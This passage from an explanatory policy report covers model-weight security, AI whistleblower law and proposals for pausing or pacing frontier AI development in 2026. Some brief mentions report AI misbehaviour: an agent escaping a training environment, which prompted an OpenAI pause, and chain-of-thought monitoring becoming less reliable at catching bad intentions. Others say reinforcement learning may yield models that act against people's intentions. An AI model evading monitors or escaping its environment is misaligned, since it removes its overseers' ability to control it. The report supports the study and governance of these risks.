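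The attackers at each level may also be growing stronger. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. The break-in suggests that AI can give a small team abilities that RAND's experts, judging the threat in 2024, would have expected only from a larger one, though it does not mean the researchers could have taken any weights.

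### Cost and slower research

Strong security makes ordinary work harder, because researchers need to run experiments on large models, engineers need to fix faults quickly, and customers need access over the internet. RAND found that SL4 would reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels would. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

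Developers can reduce this burden by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. An engineer might submit an experiment through a narrow software interface that returns only the results. RAND's experts also strongly favored confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it, though they did not consider the technology ready for production in mid-2024.

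It is still uncertain how much productivity labs would lose under the strictest measures. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into physical security for the prototypes. Anthropic also aims to complete most of a long list of broader security improvements by July 2027.

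A legal minimum would impose these delays on competitors too. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A US rule would not slow developers in other countries, but it would make it harder for them to catch up by stealing American models.

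### Whether a company can resist a state

Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought SL3 might be enough against everyone. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. When it published version 3 of its policy, Anthropic similarly wrote that it probably could not achieve some of the strongest protections against state-level misuse on its own.

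This is a reason not to promise complete protection, but partial protection is still worthwhile. By RAND's definitions, the leading states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A developer at SL4 would stop most standard operations. To steal the model, a state would then have to use its best people and most valuable undisclosed vulnerabilities, and it might decide that another target was worth more.

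Rosen wants governments to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which companies lack. This would help most if the law also set minimum security requirements, because a warning about a particular hacking group is of little use to a company that has not secured its backups.

### Security rules and open weights

Developers of open models deliberately publish their weights, while other companies try to protect theirs. Publication has benefits, such as letting a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient data to an AI company. But it also makes misuse harder to monitor, as the US Commerce Department's NTIA notes in its report on open models. A summer 2026 open letter, described in *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), defended the importance of open models.

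Current law mostly avoids the conflict between securing model weights and publishing them. SB 53's security provision covers only unreleased weights. The EU Code's security measures stop applying to a model once its weights are public, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. A developer can therefore protect a model's weights from theft and later publish them, if it meets its other duties. Signatories to the EU Code must first judge the systemic risks of publication acceptable.

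A mandatory security level based on a model's dangers would be harder to reconcile with open release. If a law required SL4 because a model could help make a biological weapon, letting the developer post the weights online would defeat the purpose. RAND recommends deciding first whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. If they do, the company should not publish the weights; otherwise, it has no public-safety reason to pay for SL4.

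The value of securing a model's weights depends on how soon a free model offers the same abilities. If open developers need eight months to match a closed model, preventing a theft gives software companies up to eight months to find and fix the flaws that the model could exploit. Supporters of open models can reply that security achieves little when the delay is short, and it achieves almost nothing if an equally capable model is already available to download.

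## Protection for staff who report dangers

Employees often know about a weak safeguard long before an auditor or regulator does, as William Saunders did with OpenAI's access controls. But ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts. If an engineer found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company could lawfully fire the engineer in many states for telling the authorities, because no US law forbids building such a model.

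Staff of AI companies described this gap in June 2024 and asked their employers to close it. California has since enacted a partial remedy, and one in Illinois will take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state's AI law protects an employee who goes to the press.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly. OpenAI wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company. He refused, although this put at risk equity worth roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that supports staff who raise concerns and campaigns for stronger protection.

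On May 17, the news site Vox described the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Those who signed could never criticize the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Similar terms appear to have dated back to 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them, but the secrecy clause had kept the terms from the public.

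Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also promised to drop the clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release most people who had signed. Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements that summer. Both companies acted voluntarily, so other developers could still use such terms.

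### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, helped organize an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on June 4, 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, a former employee there. Six signers stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, endorsed the letter.

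The signers argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. Confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be causing the problem. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. **Criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
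2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could raise concerns in a verifiably anonymous way with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. **Open discussion.** The company would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. **Going public.** The company would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

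In the fourth principle, the signers accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first. Until then, the signers wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, open since that April. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The commission has not announced any action.

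Company policies have since diverged. In an assessment that AIWI cites, the Future of Life Institute scored developers out of ten on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety concerns. Anthropic got ten, OpenAI and Google got seven, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got zero. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. AIWI reviewed the policy and found that its promises against retaliation might not be legally binding.

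### Who can report what in California

SB 53 added a section on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. According to the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one.

Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that this could mean a few members of a safety team or a large share of the workforce. In this part of the law, critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights that cause only a loss of property, even though the company would not have to report such thefts. This definition might cover anyone who works on information security, but a court may have to decide.

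A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a false statement about the company's safety framework. The employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This second ground addresses the gap that the letter described.

In either case the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation or danger, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. For a danger, the employee must also reasonably believe that it meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a high threshold. An employee who expected 40 deaths would not meet it. One who expected hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either, because the definition counts harm from a single incident. LawAI worries that staff who can't calculate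 such figures will say nothing.

The law protects employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their managers or any other covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists, independent evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services as recipients, although older rules allow staff to report violations of law to that office.

California's general whistleblower law, which predates SB 53, protects all employees who report violations of any law to a government agency. SB 53 gave companies new duties, so this protection now extends to employees who report breaches of those duties, even if SB 53's own protections do not cover them. For example, the general law protects a salesperson who tells the Attorney General that a developer hid an incident it had to report.

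### The internal channel and the remedies

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses, so a safety team's warning should reach the board even if a middle manager wants to suppress it.

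Anonymity may be hard to preserve. If only five people have seen a test result, a manager can guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that the law does not expressly forbid companies from trying to find out. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to sue over retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a weakly supported suspicion has therefore used the channel properly, yet may have no claim under this section if the company identifies and fires them.

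In court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether other staff would be afraid to speak without such an order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

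The shift in the burden of proof matters because companies rarely give a safety warning as the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A former xAI engineer has sued in a California court, similarly alleging that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

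The fine for retaliation is small. California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, while other violations of SB 53 can carry fines of up to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Damages from a lawsuit are a stronger deterrent, but the employee has to sue.

Even with full protection, an employee could warn the state of a serious danger and see the company go ahead. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. No federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks either.

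### Arguments about the definition

Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy, who was an early supporter of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that the final text was disappointing because it protected "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, also calls the definition of who is protected narrow and unprecedented.

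Limiting protection by job title excludes some well-founded warnings and does little to reduce bad ones. The main argument for a narrow definition is that safety staff are best placed to judge a catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed. But the requirement for reasonable cause already excludes wild speculation, whoever makes the report, and an engineer who happens to see a convincing test result has the same evidence as the person who ran the test.

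### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 protects covered employees and requires an internal reporting process. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for reporting violations of SB 315 in good faith, according to LegiScan. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable cause, because it depends mainly on whether the employee was honest. SB 315 creates no right to sue, but the Whistleblower Act already lets employees sue their employers. Since 2025, that act has also protected employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

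LawAI explains that New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Significant harm to one person can be enough, which is a much lower threshold than SB 53's. Employees must usually try to tell their employer before going to the authorities, unless the danger is imminent and serious.

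The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects the widest group of people, including job applicants, former staff, contractors, and the employees of contractors and suppliers. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation, which LawAI considers important for AI because in many San Francisco Bay Area couples both partners work in the industry. The directive has expressly covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the AI Office has its own channel for anonymous reports.

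The directive protects staff who report breaches of EU law, but not those who report dangers that involve no such breach. This limitation matters less for the most capable models because their developers have a duty to reduce systemic risks. An employee who believes that a company is ignoring a serious danger will therefore often have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of that duty.

### The federal bill

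Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. Its sponsors from both parties include Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill was still in the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Unless it is enacted first, it will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a separate discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office dated June 2026, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

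Grassley's bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whatever the size of the company's models. It would protect them when they report violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress. A worker who won a case could get their job back, twice the lost pay, and compensation for other losses. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to punish a protected report, or force the dispute into private arbitration.

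In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several weaknesses. The most serious is that a worker who reports a danger would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to it. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new committee, and courts might need years to decide what counts as appropriate.

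The bill also covers only violations of federal law, and most of the legal duties on frontier developers come from the states. It therefore might not protect a researcher who reported a false statement that violated SB 53. Nor does the bill expressly count equity that an employee has yet to earn as lost pay. Self-reported figures put the median annual pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, so a court might leave out about half of what a dismissed engineer had lost.

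Gitau and colleagues want this compensation included. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and protection for foreign staff whose right to stay in the United States depends on their employer.

### Three people who report the same danger

Suppose a large frontier developer finds in testing that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The filters meant to block such requests fail half the time. Managers decide to release the model next week anyway. The company's framework promises only to "consider" further safeguards, so the release probably does not violate it.

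Three people report the danger to the authorities: an evaluator on the company's staff who ran the test, an engineer on the billing team who read the results in a shared document, and a self-employed biologist the company hired to help with the test. The table shows whether each would have protection if this happened in different places.

| | Evaluator | Billing engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
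| California | Yes, as a covered employee | No, unless the report also shows a violation of law | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | Yes | Yes, under the general Whistleblower Act | Usually no |
| New York, general law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law | Same | Same |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Same | Same |

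The billing engineer in California would be protected if the company had promised in its safety framework to withhold any model whose filters failed. Releasing such a model would then violate SB 53, and every employee who reported the violation would be protected. A precise safety framework therefore protects more of a company's staff than a vague one.

The weak protection for contractors is a serious gap because AI companies often use them to attack their models and test for dangerous abilities. Employees of outside evaluators such as METR have even less protection. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers them, although they may be the first to notice that a company has misreported its test results.

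### The right to go public

Lawmakers have adopted the letter's requests unevenly. The EU column in this table describes the whistleblower directive and the AI Office's reporting channel.

| Request | California SB 53 | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism | Enacted for protected reports; absent for public criticism | Enacted for protected reports | Proposed for protected reports |
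| Anonymous channel | Enacted inside large developers; absent for an independent organization | Enacted for reports to the AI Office | Absent |
| Culture of open criticism | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Going public when other channels fail | Absent | Enacted for breaches of EU law | Absent |

Legislatures can make sure that staff know their rights, even if they can hardly mandate a culture of open criticism. SB 53 requires developers either to display a notice of these rights in the workplace or to send every covered employee a written one each year.

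Only the EU grants a right to go public similar to the one in the letter. Under the directive, a person may publicize a suspected breach if they have reported it to the authorities and received no appropriate response, usually within three months. They may also go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would probably not deal with the problem.

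In California, the evaluator in the example could tell the Attorney General but would have no clear protection for calling a newspaper, even the day before the release. Gitau and colleagues write that protecting employees who go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. They recommend such protection under conditions similar to the EU's, but not for disclosures of classified information.

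Companies have legitimate reasons to oppose staff disclosing dangers publicly. A leaked test report could teach readers how to make a dangerous virus or reveal a flaw that attackers could use, and nobody can retract it. Employees may also be wrong about a danger when they know only part of the evidence. Both objections support requiring staff to go to a regulator first, if the regulator can act. That requirement is harder to justify in California, where the Attorney General may be unable to stop a lawful but dangerous release.

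### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). On October 8 the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups denying wrongdoing.

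Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that the company gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behavior open to monitoring. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared the company's statements about the case had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

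OpenAI responded on October 9 that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the information or the policies.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right from the public evidence, because OpenAI has not published its findings. An AI company has to be able to punish staff, including safety staff, who handle secrets carelessly, because those secrets may include security flaws. But a company can also easily remove a critic by accusing them of mishandling information.

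SB 53 might not help the three researchers much. As safety researchers, they were probably covered employees, but the law does not protect reports to an outside evaluator. The Right to Warn letter had asked for a channel to that kind of independent organization. The researchers would have a better case if they had also warned their managers about a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for breaking its information rules.

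No lawsuit by the three had become public by early December. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on its whistleblower protections. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Current employees may be able to supply what is missing, and California's general whistleblower law protects them if they give information to a public body investigating the company and reasonably believe that the information shows a violation of law.

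### Resignations and public warnings

Other employees have quit their jobs to speak out. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to the trade publication Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

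Public warnings from staff who resign can influence legislators faster than a confidential report. According to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Coxon's resignation was the main motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill that Senators Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating in September. But people who resign usually remain bound, as Kokotajlo did, by the confidentiality agreements they signed when they were hired. They can say that a company is reckless, but may not be free to publish the test results or internal messages that would prove it.

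On October 8, the day the dismissed researchers published their letter, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many left, legislators would see how little confidence these employees have in their employers, and the companies would lose skills they need. But the companies would also lose many of the people SB 53 protects best. Former employees cannot see the next model's test results, so fewer people inside could recognize and report a danger.

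## Slowing or stopping development

An employee's warning achieves little unless someone can stop the work it concerns. Researchers and lab staff have asked for measures ranging from an immediate pause by every company to tools for slowing or stopping development that governments might never use. The EU and some other governments can restrict or withdraw particular models. But as of early December 2026, no government has enacted a mechanism for pacing, the deliberate control of the speed of frontier AI development across companies and countries.

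### Four different requests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed the letter. No leading lab stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

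In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Unlike a six-month pause, the ban would have no fixed end date. The statement does not specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met.

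A narrower request is for a company to halt work on a single model if tests show it is too dangerous. More than 90% of the specialists surveyed in 2023 agreed that labs should do this. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, extends the idea to competitors. A developer whose model failed dangerous-capability evaluations would pause some of its research and notify other developers, which would pause related work. They would all resume only after adding safeguards and reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, set by a contract between companies, overseen by a shared auditor, or required by law.

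The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, the most recent large request, asks governments to prepare tools that could later slow every developer.

| Request | Who would stop or slow down | When | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (2023 letter) | All labs training models beyond GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months | Absent |
| Prohibition (2025 statement) | Anyone developing superintelligence | Until there is scientific agreement and public support | Absent |
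| Halt to one dangerous model | The model's developer, and perhaps its competitors | After a bad test result | Enacted in part: some governments can restrict a model's availability |
| Tools for pacing (2026 statement) | Nobody yet; potentially all frontier developers | If the need arises | Absent; a US draft bill proposes limits on capability growth |

### What the Pacing the Frontier statement asks

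The single request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is for the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, including technical methods and forms of governance.

The signers cite the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

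The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this one of the statement's main strengths, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or when to act. Among the signers, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development, while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan.

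The statement is so broad that it doesn't specify the danger level at which pacing should begin, what to measure, or who would enforce a limit. It also doesn't mention extinction or commit the signers' employers to anything. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, pointed out that it neither describes the interventions nor gives lawmakers conclusive evidence of the risk. He suggested starting with government expertise, transparency and better enforcement of chip export controls.

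OpenAI had already made a similar request in June 2026, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

### Who signed

The statement appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the number later rose to 1,324.

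Some of the most senior people in the field signed:

- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- **OpenAI:** Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer
- **Google and Google DeepMind:** Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research
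- **Thinking Machines:** John Schulman, the chief scientist

SmarterX, an AI education company, also lists Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Mowshowitz found xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute, alongside other labs and open-source developers, to work led by the US government.

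On the evening of publication the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures:

| Company | Signers counted | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn counts people who list a company as their employer, so it can include some who have left and miss those without a profile. It also counts sales, legal and office staff, though the share of researchers who signed would be more interesting. Anthropic's share would be 12% if it had 4,500 employees and about 8% if it had 6,500. The Google figure is the weakest, because it may compare signers from across Google with a staff count for only part of the company. Trask counted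 signers by searching the website's text, which could have counted someone twice if their name appeared beside both a signature and a comment.

Most employees had not signed, though not necessarily because they disagreed. Some may not have seen the statement in its first hours, and others may have worried about their employer's reaction. Many senior researchers signed under their own names, so the list is better evidence of their views than of opinion across whole companies.

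### Too weak, or too helpful to rivals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks the statement understates the danger. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares objected to its opening, which describes a dramatically better future as possible but "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

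Soares also objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity, and that security measures would be useless against a machine that kept improving itself. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", but he was still glad that the statement existed. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought that many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop". He was probably right, since several signers said they opposed stopping or were unsure whether even a slowdown would be needed. But under the wording they signed, a government could fund a few research projects on pacing and truthfully say it had done what they asked.

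The opposite objection is that slowing down helps rivals. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it stops alone for six months, it restarts two months behind, and a company that may care less about safety has the most capable model. If both stop for six months, the lead remains four months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk acting alone.

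The objection is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against an agreement that covers everyone. Such an agreement would be difficult to reach. American companies could agree among themselves and still lose ground to Chinese developers, whose best open models were only months behind in late 2026. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that the strongest reason to continue development is that defenders will need powerful AI of their own to secure computer systems and respond to dangerous AI agents. He does not think this justifies recklessness, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety requirements.

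Short unilateral pauses have proved possible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. Outsiders have little way to judge how much work stopped or how far the pause set the company back.

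### What a pacing system would need

A pacing system needs a quantity to measure, a limit on that quantity, a way to verify that developers stay within the limit, and a response when a developer exceeds it. Most proposals have focused on measurement.

Current laws use training compute as their measure, which governments could verify by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so a fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute between different kinds of work. These figures could show research speeding up before a new model appears, though Anthropic expects its own numbers would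 change if companies coordinated to slow down.

Verification is difficult because it requires access to a company's most valuable secrets. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

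Such an arrangement could still work for pacing, because an auditor would need to announce only whether a company was within the limit. Competitors would have to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Companies that stay below the limit give something up, so they have little reason to keep doing so if a competitor passes it and nothing happens. Governments could impose fines, block the model's release or restrict the company's access to chips, but a private agreement offers few options beyond criticism and withdrawal.

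### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026) proposed using perplexity, a measure that companies already track. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. Models learn to make these predictions during pretraining, the first stage of training, by reading a vast amount of text.

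If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens that actually come next, its loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3, or about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that number, about 2.15, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better.

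Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reached a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He had warned in his September essay that reading the reasoning was becoming a less reliable method.

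On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, broadened the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

The proposal supplies a measure and a principle for setting limits but, as Constantin notes, does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman linked the idea to the White House accord, whose signers had promised to develop safety standards, but the accord contains no perplexity limit.

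Companies are hard to compare by a single number. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 105. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 210, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second looks far more advanced. An auditor could avoid this by testing every model on the same text and calculating loss per character.

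### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The measure ignores what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using a general capability score:

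| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost identical | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower, so better, for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. OpenAI's data support this criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrict companies more now than it would have in 2024.

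Kaplan also objects that companies could easily avoid the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. A cap on pretraining could also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice tasks, called environments, for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

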